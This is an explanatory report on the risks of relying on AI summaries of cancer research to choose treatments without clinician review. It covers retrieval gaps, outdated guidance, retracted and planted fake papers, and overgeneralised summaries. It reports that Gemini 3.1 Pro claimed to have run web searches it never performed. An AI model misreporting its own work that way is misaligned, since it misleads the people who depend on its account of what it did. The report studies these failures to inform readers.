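# Risks of using AI summaries of published research to propose cancer treatments for individual patients without clinician review

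## How cancer treatments are chosen and where language models come in

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. A person with cancer, or a relative, can give it a diagnosis, a list of past treatments and a genetic test report and ask what to try next. Within minutes, the model can search published trials, guidelines and case reports and write a treatment proposal with references. Doctors do much the same with tools built for them. The proposal may well be right, but the danger is that someone acts on it before a qualified person has checked it. The proposal can go wrong long before the model names a drug, because researchers publish results about groups of patients and the question is about one patient.

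### From the laboratory to the clinic

A cancer drug usually starts as a compound that kills tumour cells in a dish or shrinks tumours in mice. Most of these compounds never help a patient. Case reports are a little more relevant to patient care because they describe one or a few people who did unexpectedly well or badly on a treatment. But readers can't tell from such a report what would have happened without the treatment, and doctors seldom write up the patients in whom it did nothing.

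Trials in people come in phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen volunteers, often with different cancers, mainly to find a dose they can tolerate. In phase 2, they give that dose to perhaps a hundred people with one kind of cancer and look for signs that it works, often without a comparison group. In phase 3, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the new treatment or the current standard one. Researchers usually need a phase 3 trial to say with much confidence that the drug, rather than luck or the choice of patients, explains the results.

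Trial reports, and AI summaries of them, lean on a few measures:

- Response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, commonly at least 30% in total diameter on scans.
- Progression-free survival is the time from joining the trial until the cancer grows or the patient dies.
- Overall survival is the time from joining the trial until death from any cause.
- A hazard ratio is the rate at which an event such as death occurs in the new-treatment group, divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a figure below 1 favours the new treatment.

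Response rate and progression-free survival are surrogate endpoints, which researchers use as substitutes for measuring whether patients live longer or better. Researchers like them because they can be measured sooner, but a drug can improve either one without lengthening patients' lives.

Hazard ratios are easy to misread. Suppose half the patients on standard treatment die within 10 months, and a new drug has a hazard ratio for death of 0.70. If both death rates stay constant over time, median survival rises to 10 ÷ 0.70, or about 14 months, and the share of patients alive at two years rises from 19% to 31%. Summarizing this as "30% fewer patients die" would be wrong. The share who have died by two years falls from 81% to 69%, a reduction of about 15%, and with long enough follow-up all the patients in both groups will have died.

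A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a defined group of patients. For serious diseases, the FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, without waiting for survival data, and ask for confirmation later. Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug to patients outside the defined group, which is called off-label use.

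Approval makes a drug available, and guidelines recommend when to use it. Expert bodies such as the NCCN in the United States and ESMO in Europe publish these guidelines and revise them regularly. OncLive's *Experts Unpack the Most Notable NCCN Guideline Changes Heading Into 2026* describes a typical change. In the first 2026 version of its guideline for non-small cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer, the NCCN added the drug datopotamab deruxtecan as a preferred second-line treatment. The recommendation covers patients whose tumours carry a mutation in the gene EGFR and whose disease has progressed after a first treatment with osimertinib plus chemotherapy. For patients who started on one of the other preferred treatments, the drug is recommended as third-line therapy instead. A sentence like "guidelines now prefer datopotamab deruxtecan for lung cancer" omits all of these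 conditions, which make up most of the NCCN's decision.

An oncologist makes the final choice of treatment, or a tumour board, a meeting of specialists, agrees on a recommendation for the patient. The choice depends on the type and stage of the cancer, its genetics and its response to earlier treatment, according to Benson, Elia and colleagues (2025) in *A Narrative Review on the Application of Large Language Models*. Markman (2026), in *The Growing Role of AI in Cancer Care*, adds the patient's other illnesses and medicines, any of which can make an otherwise good cancer drug unsuitable. Markman, an oncologist at the City of Hope cancer centre, thinks specialists can no longer keep all of this in mind, and calls AI "essential" for that reason. He also wants it to work like a "curbside opinion", informal advice from a colleague that a doctor weighs and is free to ignore.

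### How a model arrives at an answer

In its simplest use, an LLM writes from memory. During training, developers have it repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection, adjusting its internal numbers each time to make the right continuation more likely. The model ends up with statistical associations rather than a stored library of papers, and these associations tend to be reliable where thousands of documents agree and much less reliable for a single obscure trial. Training also stops at some date, so the memory of a model whose training text ended in mid-2025 would not include the NCCN's changes to its lung cancer recommendations for 2026. Because the choice of each fragment usually involves some chance, the same question can also produce different answers. Benson and colleagues want researchers to repeat every test several times for this reason, and found that many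 had not.

The usual remedy for a model's missing or outdated knowledge is to let it look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, software turns the question into a search, fetches passages that seem to match, and gives them to the model, which writes its answer from them. Moser, Buchecker and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes toward large language model-based Artificial Intelligence systems as an information source*, stress that the material should come from trusted sources. In an early study that Benson and colleagues describe, GPT-4 recognised high-risk polyps better and gave less false information when it had guidelines on colorectal polyps and screening than when it didn't. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but retrieval-augmented answers still depend on the search. If it misses the decisive trial, the model writes a fluent answer without it.

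An agent goes further by using a set of tools to pursue a goal. The model runs a search, uses the results to choose the next one, and writes a report after dozens of rounds. FreedomIntelligence's *OpenClaw-Medical-Skills tooluniverse-precision-oncology*, a free add-on for agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, applies this process to cancer. It instructs the agent to interpret a tumour's mutations, identify FDA-approved drugs, look for ways the tumour might resist them, find matching clinical trials, and recommend treatments. Its description is written for oncologists, but anyone who can paste a few lines into a terminal can install it.

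### From case description to reader

A treatment proposal goes through the same steps however the model works, and each step can go wrong differently. For example, suppose a woman has EGFR-mutated lung cancer that has grown despite osimertinib and chemotherapy, and her daughter asks an AI agent what treatment to try next.

The daughter first has to describe the case by typing in the diagnosis and the drugs so far, and perhaps uploading the latest scan report. The answer can't take into account anything she leaves out. Datopotamab deruxtecan can cause dangerous inflammation of the lungs, so a history of lung disease matters a great deal. So does her mother's performance status, a score of how well a patient functions day to day (on the ECOG scale, 0 is fully active and 4 is completely disabled). Even people who know the tools well make mistakes when describing a case. GreenRobot's *I created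 a tool to audit cancer treatment plans* (2026) includes a sample report from a program that searches official sources such as the US trial registry, and describes it as more thorough than an answer from ChatGPT. A later note on the same page says the developer got the cancer's subtype wrong when generating the report.

Next the agent searches and gets back some of the relevant papers, often only as abstracts. It summarises each trial in a sentence or two, which leaves little room to describe who took part or what the treatment was compared with. It then has to judge whether the results apply to this woman, by checking whether the people in the trial were as old, as ill and as heavily treated as she is. From that it might propose the guideline's choice, a trial two hundred miles away or a drug that nobody has tested in her disease. Finally, the daughter reads the report and may take it to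 the oncologist or order something online.

Errors at one step of this process carry into later steps and become harder to see. For example, a well-referenced report on the wrong cancer subtype looks just like one on the right subtype.

### Who uses these tools

The largest figure comes from OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 23 July, which reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gave the figure as one in four of more than 800 million regular users, or a little over 200 million. If the company counted the same way both times, the number grew by roughly half in six months. The July launch also lets adults in the United States connect their medical records, which could make the case description much more complete. OpenAI warns that connected records may be out of date, and tells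 users to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider.

Most of those questions have nothing to do with cancer drugs. A more relevant source is a poll of 1,343 American adults that KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, ran in late February and early March. In the past year, 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice and 19% had used it to understand and compare treatment options for a physical problem. At some point, 13% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Among those who asked about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Around four in ten did not, though many of them may have asked about minor problems. The cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for asking AI for 19% of users, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get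 an appointment. These people would find it hardest to follow advice to check with a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, which draws on KFF's polling, reports that 29% of adults consult chatbots about health at least monthly.

There is less data on LLM use among people with cancer, and it is older. Moser and colleagues surveyed 400 radiotherapy patients in Munich between March 2024 and February 2025, and only 18.2% had ever used an LLM for anything. The patients' median age was 64, and each extra year of age was associated with slightly less interest. Of the 200 professionals in the same study, 69.5% had used an LLM. EMARKETER's *Oncologists report about half of cancer patients are using AI for information* cites an industry survey in which half of 1,000 US oncologists had noticed patients using AI tools by August 2025. The survey cannot support the article's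 headline, which changes half of oncologists to half of patients. Henry Litt, a cancer doctor in training at the University of Pennsylvania, says in The ASCO Post's *Online Patient Resources About AI and Cancer Found Lacking* that patients ask "all the time" about information from an AI tool. None of these figures counts requests for a treatment proposal, and the Munich figure is probably out of date.

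The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 39% of US physicians used AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. This was the most common of the 17 uses listed. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) describes OpenEvidence, a free chatbot for licensed clinicians that draws on content from leading journals and is funded by advertising from drug and device companies. The company claims 650,000 American physicians and nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. AJMC (2026) reports that OpenEvidence is now being added to the everyday software of OneOncology, a network whose community practices serve 1.5 million patients. Its reach looks smaller outside the United States. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility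 stakes* summarises a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, in which 36% used OpenEvidence and 83% used ChatGPT.

Patients, carers and outside developers also build their own tools, and Flinn (2026) describes several in *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions*. OpenOncology takes a patient's genetic findings, ranks drugs that might act on them, including existing medicines for other diseases, and assembles the supporting evidence for an oncologist to review. *A Database of Drug Repurposing Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Pantziarka, Vandeborne and Bouche, 2021) explains that repurposing is appealing because the drugs are already available, may cost less and have safety data. These advantages don't show that a drug works against a given cancer. OncoTeam, another tool, tracks blood counts and tumour markers, searches for trials and prepares questions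 for appointments. The FDA has cleared none of these tools, and their developers mostly offer them as a way to start a conversation with the care team, which is all some users want. Peter Yang, a former technology product manager, built a guide of this kind during his mother's possible fourth bout of breast cancer. He had expected AI to help most with research but found it most useful for working out whom to call about a referral.

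Whether these uses are risky depends on what happens between the AI's answer and the treatment. A proposal is "without verification" if no qualified person has compared it with both the sources and the patient's full record before someone acts on it. A daughter who opens every reference helps, but she can't judge whether a trial's patients resembled her mother, and a program that confirms each citation doesn't compare the proposal with the patient's record. Seeing a doctor doesn't guarantee verification either, since the doctor may never hear about the proposal. In the American Medical Association survey, 29% of physicians said that no patient had ever told them about using AI, while 30% thought that most of their patients probably used it. An oncologist who knows the record thoroughly but prescribes from a chatbot's summary, without opening the trial behind it, hasn't compared the proposal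 with its source.

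## How a model finds published evidence and what it misses

A cancer patient's record can run to hundreds of pages, but literature searches work best with a few words. A person or a program has to reduce the case to a query, which leaves out most of the patient's details. The search then ranks the matching papers, and the model reads the top few, often only in part.

### Turning a case into a query

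*Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* (Berman, Sundberg Malek and colleagues, 2025) describes a search system that the researchers built for a hospital in Tübingen, Germany, and tested on past cases. A molecular tumour board interprets a tumour's genetic alterations and looks for drugs that target them. The researchers copied each patient's diagnosis and mutations from the board's documents by hand. They kept only genes for which OncoKB, a database run by Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, lists clinical evidence of a link to a drug. For each gene, software searched PubMed, a free index of medical papers, using only the cancer type and gene name, as in "Occult metastatic melanoma NRAS". Longer queries that included details such as the stage returned too many irrelevant papers.

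The model, Llama-2-7b, then received the retrieved papers, the full diagnosis and the mutation, and had to name the best treatment and cite its sources. It answered every query twice, which gave 40 answers. Of the articles it cited, 76% were in PubMed and 17% didn't exist. Members of the tumour board judged only 13% of the real articles relevant to the case. They found that 32% of the answers matched the board's recommendation, another 16% were plausible alternatives, and 53% made no sense for the patient.

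One of the clinicians then wrote queries for the same cases. The share of relevant articles rose to 32% and the share of senseless answers fell to 38%, but the share of answers matching the board's recommendation also fell, to 25%. The percentages are consistent with as few as 19 rated answers in the first round and eight in the second, so the differences in answers between the rounds could easily be due to chance. The improvement in the articles is more plausible, since a clinician knows which details of a case determine the treatment.

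Llama-2-7b dates from 2023 and is very small by current standards, so its error rates are a poor guide to today's models. But a better model would still have lacked the information missing from the query. For example, one patient had cancer where the oesophagus meets the stomach, with extra copies of the gene ERBB2. The board chose trastuzumab deruxtecan because a tissue test had shown a high level of HER2, the protein this gene encodes, and the patient had already received trastuzumab. Neither fact was in the query. Clinicians on the board also said they sometimes use evidence from other cancers with the same mutation, which a query naming one cancer tends to miss. Berman and colleagues suggest running a second search without the cancer type.

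### Ranking and reading the results

Many retrieval systems rank text by similarity. Software converts the question and each passage into long lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to text with similar meanings, and picks the passages closest to the question. This works well for finding text on the right subject, but similarity alone doesn't reflect how large a study was or whether later research contradicted it. For a question about treating EGFR-mutated lung cancer, a laboratory study of cancer cells can rank as high as a phase 3 trial in patients.

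Guidelines are also hard to search because their recommendations depend on headings, flow charts and footnotes. *SentryLine* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for cancer care, criticises earlier systems for losing this structure by cutting guidelines into passages of fixed length. If one passage ends with "after osimertinib plus chemotherapy" and the next begins with "datopotamab deruxtecan, preferred", the search may return the drug without the treatment it should follow.

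The model may also see very few passages. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested a basic set-up that passed on only the top three. Adding these passages raised a small model's accuracy at staging cancers from 57.6% to 59.6%, but it reduced the share of cases in which both the stage and the reasoning were right from 50.7% to 47.2%. It also lowered the model's score on a broader set of clinicians' questions from 0.247 to 0.177.

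Agents can search repeatedly, which should help them find more studies. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven research agents to find the studies behind a table in a 2006 review. The table drew on 19 papers about how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle, and the agents could list up to 20. Each agent ran five times. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finding 54% of the papers on average, but its individual runs ranged from 37% to 74%. GPT-5.5 found 39%.

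The models were much better at extracting information from papers than at finding them. When the researchers supplied 18 of the papers and an expert's instructions, GPT-5.5 extracted about 96% of the required information correctly. The search task was hard because some of the papers date from the 1980s, and an agent could list a relevant paper that wasn't used in the review. A large recent cancer trial is much easier to find. The results are more worrying for someone with a rare cancer or few options left, because the evidence may be a handful of small studies. Romanov and colleagues also cite a 2025 systematic review by Clark and colleagues, in which searches using LLMs missed between 68% and 96% of the relevant studies.

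Users can't always tell whether a model has run a search. In another part of the same work, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly failed to run the web searches the researchers requested and typically produced text stating that it had run them.

### Abstracts and paywalls

A model may find a paper but be unable to read all of it. PubMed shows most abstracts for free, but many journals charge for the full text. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) reports that the scientific material available to chatbots is typically limited to open-access or other public articles, which make up 30–50% of published studies. Of the real papers that the agents cited in the heart muscle test, 37% were behind a paywall. A model that cites such a paper may therefore be relying on its abstract or on another article's description of it.

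An abstract usually has room for the main result and the most common side effects. It seldom gives every reason patients were excluded, the number who needed a lower dose, or the treatments the comparison group received later. If a lung cancer trial excluded everyone who had previously had lung inflammation, a reader would probably have to open the full paper or its protocol to find out.

Models make mistakes about this kind of context even when they have the whole paper. Romanov and colleagues gave seven models papers to extract data from. The models extracted measurements correctly at least 99% of the time, but identified the biological preparation behind them in only 81% of cases. The equivalent mistake in oncology would be to report a response rate correctly but attach it to the wrong group of patients. That mistake is harder to avoid when a model has only the abstract, which omits much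 of the description of the patients.

The NCCN's guidelines are free to read but require registration, so an ordinary web search may instead return news coverage, an old copy or a journal article about the guideline. News coverage such as OncLive's account of the 2026 changes is useful for learning what is new, but it doesn't include all the recommendations that stayed the same.

### Outdated knowledge

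Cancer treatment changes quickly. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* attributes this to the growing number of trials, rapid changes to drug labels and new uses tied to biomarkers, which are measurable features such as mutations that predict whether a drug will work. A model that answers from memory misses whatever came after its training text ended. It can also give too much weight to older advice, because writers have had years to repeat it.

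Huang and colleagues give the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a drug for advanced cancer of the bladder and urinary tract. It had accelerated approval in the United States and had shrunk tumours in 27% of previously treated patients. In 2024, the European Association of Urology's guideline recommended considering it after chemotherapy and immunotherapy had failed. Further research didn't confirm a survival benefit, the drug lost its US approval for this cancer, and the 2025 guideline dropped the recommendation. If a model's training text predates these changes, it will include a response rate, an approval and a guideline that all favour the drug. A search may not correct this, because searching for the drug and the cancer still returns the study with the 27% response rate, and nothing in that paper shows that the advice has since changed.

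The rules for staging change too. Until the end of 2024, a 3.5 cm lung tumour that had spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, on the same side as the tumour, was stage IIIA, for which surgery after drug treatment was an expected option. Since January 2025 it has been stage IIIB, which usually points towards chemotherapy and radiation without surgery. Huang and colleagues tested several models on 1,992 cases under current staging rules. Claude Opus 4.6 got 67.3% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.6% and GPT-5.4 65.1%. Some of the errors were probably failures of reasoning rather than outdated knowledge, but the scores don't separate the two.

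*AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (Zhai, Bar and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that AI systems can recommend withdrawn drugs. Three specialists rated answers from five AI systems to 50 questions about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, without knowing which system had written which answer. Four of the systems recommended belantamab mafodotin in at least one answer, although it was off the market at the time because its manufacturer had withdrawn it. Two recommended melflufen, which was also off the US market. All five often left out talquetamab, a newer drug that would have suited some of the patients.

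One of the four systems that recommended belantamab mafodotin was Myelo, a chatbot from the International Myeloma Foundation that retrieves documents before answering, so retrieval didn't reliably prevent this error. The top-scoring system was HopeAI, an agent whose maker is among the authors' affiliations, and the paper doesn't report it recommending either withdrawn drug. The paper describes the general-purpose models in one place as answering from memory and in another as having live search, so it isn't clear what went wrong in them. All of them date from 2024, but according to *SentryLine*, no earlier clinical question-answering system detects recommendations that newer ones have replaced. Its developers present their own system as the solution, so they have an obvious interest in saying this.

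### Results that never reach a journal

A search that finds every published paper on a drug could still make the drug look more effective than it is, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish successes than failures. This is called publication bias, and case reports are especially prone to it.

In a hypothetical case, an oncologist gives ten patients with a rare cancer a drug approved for another disease, and one patient's tumour shrinks. The oncologist publishes a report on that patient, but no one reports the other nine. The response rate in the published literature is therefore 100%, although only 10% of the treated patients responded.

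More case reports don't correct for the patients who go unreported. Suppose 20 hospitals each give a drug to 10 patients and publish a case report on the one who responds. A model could then truthfully write that 20 published reports describe tumours shrinking on this drug. The response rate is still 10%, which is weaker support than that sentence suggests, and some of those 20 tumours may have shrunk because of an earlier treatment. The other 180 patients had the side effects and the delay without any benefit, and no search of the journals would find them.

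Trials can mislead in the same way. With the usual statistical threshold, about one in 40 trials of a useless drug will seem to show a significant benefit by chance. If that trial is published and most of the others aren't, a model that searches journals will find the positive trial but few of those that showed no benefit.

Trial registries can help identify unpublished trials because researchers generally list a trial there before it starts. For example, an agent that checks a registry can find that five trials finished years ago and only one led to a paper, though it may still be unable to find the results of the other four. The clinicians in Tübingen also wanted the search to include conference abstracts and posters, since the newest trial results tend to appear there first.

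### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers that turn out to contain serious errors or misconduct, but they usually leave them online with a warning. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a *Breast Cancer Research* paper retracted in May 2025. The publisher's page has a bold red banner and PubMed labels the article as retracted, so a person who opened either would see the problem at once. But a model might receive only the abstract, or a copy saved before the retraction. Tay points out in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* that retractions are especially easy to miss in uploaded PDFs, because the file may carry no warning.

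Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted papers, most of them medical, including one on diagnosing ovarian cancer. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the papers. Three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't answer all five correctly for any paper.

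The first two questions are the most relevant to treatment proposals, since a patient looking for a drug is unlikely to ask about retractions. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning for two of the 15 topics, and SciSpace did so for eight. These figures may make the tools look better than they are, because a tool that failed to find the paper got credit for leaving it out. The scoring of the later questions was strict, however, and an answer that called a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong.

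Models differ widely in how often they rely on retracted papers. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem cell paper. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. The questions closely matched the retracted papers, so ordinary questions would lead to them much less often. Asking a chatbot to screen a list of references for retractions isn't a dependable solution. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that 21 chatbots were unreliable at finding the retracted papers in a list of 132 publications, and that repeating the same prompt produced different results.

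Models released in 2026 may do better, especially if they open the publisher's page. Search tools can also keep retracted papers away from the model. Tay suspects that some academic tools rank papers flagged as retracted so low that the model is unlikely to use them, and suggests it might be better to exclude them altogether, as Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant do.

### Fake papers and clinics' websites

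A retracted paper has at least been through a journal, whereas a preprint is posted online without peer review. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would pick it up. They published two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The preprints included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one included a statement that it was entirely made up.

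By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some of these answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, where the mistake is easier to understand because the only pages about it were fake. Others came from describing symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots first suggested ordinary explanations such as allergies and reached bixonimania only after she had ruled those out. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India made the same mistake, citing the preprints in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made the condition look more credible to the models.

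The chatbots involved are now more than two years old, and the preprint server has removed both papers. The experiment is still relevant to cancer because a patient who has run out of standard treatments may ask about an obscure compound that only a few pages discuss. If its sellers wrote those pages, the search can't find a better source.

Companies can also influence searches on subjects with plenty of good evidence. *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (SFU News, 2026) describes research from Simon Fraser University, published in November. The researchers asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" and collected 5,025 links from 540 queries. Of those links, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments and 3.7% led to government and other public institutions. The share of commercial links was 53% for Meta's Llama,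 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok.

The questions concerned Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, so these percentages don't measure how often chatbots send people with cancer to private clinics. They also count links rather than recommendations, and a chatbot can link to a clinic while warning against its treatment. But the gap between Llama and Grok suggests that searching the web doesn't inevitably lead to commercial sources. Some of the links also appeared to result from deliberate manipulation. About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism that the researchers hadn't asked about. The researchers believe these clinics created pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches.

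## How a summary changes what a trial found

Even when the search returns the right trial, the model has to shorten a paper of several thousand words to a sentence or two. A summary with no wrong numbers can still lead the reader to believe something the trial didn't show.

### One trial, reworded

In this invented trial, researchers randomly assign 400 people to chemotherapy alone or chemotherapy plus drug X. All have advanced stomach cancer that has grown after one earlier treatment, and a performance status of 0 or 1. Median progression-free survival is 5 months with chemotherapy alone and 7 months with drug X added, with a hazard ratio of 0.70. Overall survival doesn't differ, and half the patients in each group die within 14 months. Serious side effects are more common with drug X.

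A fair summary might read: "In fairly fit patients whose advanced stomach cancer had grown after one treatment, adding drug X to chemotherapy lengthened median progression-free survival from 5 to 7 months, but patients did not live longer and had more serious side effects." A report covering ten trials has little room for a sentence this long about each one.

A summary can easily drop the qualifiers from a trial's result. "Drug X delayed progression in patients with advanced stomach cancer" is still true of the people in the trial, but it omits that they were fairly fit, had received only one earlier treatment and took the drug alongside chemotherapy. Changing "delayed" to "delays" turns a result in 400 people into a claim about what the drug does in general, including in people who were too ill to join the trial.

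"Progression-free survival" is an awkward phrase, so a summary for lay readers might say that drug X helps patients "live longer without their cancer growing". That is defensible, but many readers will remember only "live longer". Shortening it to "improves survival" makes it false, because the typical patient on drug X went about two months longer before the cancer grew but lived no longer than the typical patient without it.

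A summary that says "Drug X cuts the risk of progression by 30%" also leaves out how long the drug delays progression. The same hazard ratio would fit medians of 5 and 7 weeks, or of 5 and 7 years. If the rates stay constant over time, 56% of patients on chemotherapy alone will have progressed or died by six months, compared with 44% of those who also take the drug. A reader can't work out that difference of 12 people in every 100 from the 30% alone.

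Finally, "patients with advanced stomach cancer should consider drug X" turns a finding into advice. The researchers may have avoided saying this because the drug didn't help patients live longer. Some patients would still accept more side effects for two extra months before the cancer grows, and others wouldn't. The summary no longer contains the information they would need to decide.

### How often models broaden a claim

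Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured some of these changes. They had ten models write 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of them from abstracts and 600 from full articles. The 200 abstracts came from leading journals, half of them medical, and the 100 full articles all reported clinical studies. Two specialists then marked every original and every summary for three kinds of generalisation:

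- A generic claim describes a whole category without a number or a word such as "some", as in "statins reduce heart attacks".
- A present-tense claim describes a past result as something that holds now.
- An action-guiding claim recommends doing something.

If a summary contained any of these and the original contained none, the researchers counted an overgeneralisation, meaning a result stated more broadly than in the study itself.

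One of the originals reported a trial in which either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary from Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. According to the abstract of another original, a procedure for patients with severely blocked leg arteries and no conventional options left "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary changed this to "a safe and effective treatment option". A person with cancer who has run out of standard treatments would be asking about much the same kind of evidence.

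Models differed widely in how often their summaries contained a broad claim. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained one. The table gives the share of summaries with a broad claim, first when the researchers asked only for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
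| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim across the models, with worse results for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prompt telling the model to work step by step made no clear difference. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, without having tested it, that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may make inaccuracies more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it. Newer models also tended to broaden claims more than older ones. The researchers think this may be because people rating answers during training preferred confident, widely applicable answers to careful ones. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76%, but most people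 use chat apps that don't offer this setting.

The paper reports that Claude's summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals, but this offers limited reassurance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained broad claims in 40% of cases, twice the rate in the abstracts, and the test was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

The researchers compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise new studies for other doctors. It had covered all 100 of the full articles. Its summaries were not detectably more likely than the articles to contain broad claims. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined, the odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times the odds for the specialists' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

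The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", a misstatement of risk much like the one in the invented trial. Odds are the share of summaries with a broad claim divided by the share without one. If a third of the specialists' summaries contained a broad claim, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 71% of the models' summaries did, which is a large difference but only about twice the specialists' share.

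A bigger limitation is that the researchers compared each summary with its source but didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. Some of the changes they counted seem harmless. In one study, drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats, and a model wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The models rarely turned a finding into a recommendation, which is the change that matters most for a treatment proposal. The published breakdown covers four of the older models, which each summarised 200 abstracts after a simple request. Each model added a recommendation to three to six summaries and removed one from four to ten. But the models were asked only to summarise, and someone who asks what treatment to try will get a recommendation anyway.

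All ten models are now out of date, and no one seems to have published a direct repeat with models released in 2026. The closest study is *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), a survey that showed 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 short research conclusions with different wordings. Compared with laypeople, psychologists and biomedical researchers rated generic conclusions as less widely applicable and less credible, while both models rated them higher on both measures. ChatGPT-5's credibility ratings were about one point above laypeople's on a five-point scale.

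People and models in the survey also chose the best way to report a moderately large, statistically significant treatment effect. Only 6% of people chose the unqualified claim "XYZ is an effective treatment", but ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time. Most people chose a version beginning with "This study suggests", and so did DeepSeek. Choosing a sentence in a survey differs from summarising a paper, and neither model is current. Still, ChatGPT-5's answers give little reason to think the problem disappeared with the older models.

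### Claims that aren't in the source

A summary can also go wrong because of what the model adds. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, took 200 completed trials from the US registry, 146 of them in cancer. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every trial separately for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. Williams instructed the models to use only the registry record and to acknowledge missing data rather than fill the gaps.

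One person scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for fully faithful. Unsupported claims were the main failure, with an average score of 1.55. Factual accuracy, which covers figures such as effect sizes, averaged 2.29, and reporting of statistical significance and confidence intervals averaged 2.73. These averages are rough because they come from one scorer and 51 summaries. An unsupported claim may also be true, as when a model correctly explains how a drug works but the registry record doesn't mention it. But a reader can't tell which sentences came from the trial and which came from the model's training.

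Williams then gave the models ten related PubMed abstracts for each trial to test whether retrieval would help. A smaller model scored all the summaries by estimating, from 0 to 1, how likely each sentence was to follow from the registry record. Without retrieval, the three models' averages were between 0.16 and 0.25. Retrieval raised the overall average by 0.0125. This improvement was statistically significant because 1,800 pairs of summaries are enough to detect a tiny change, but a reader would be unlikely to notice it.

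The automatic score also barely correlated with the human scores for unsupported claims. A plausible sentence about the drug can score well even if nothing in the record supports it. So the experiment doesn't show whether retrieval reduced unsupported claims, the most common failure.

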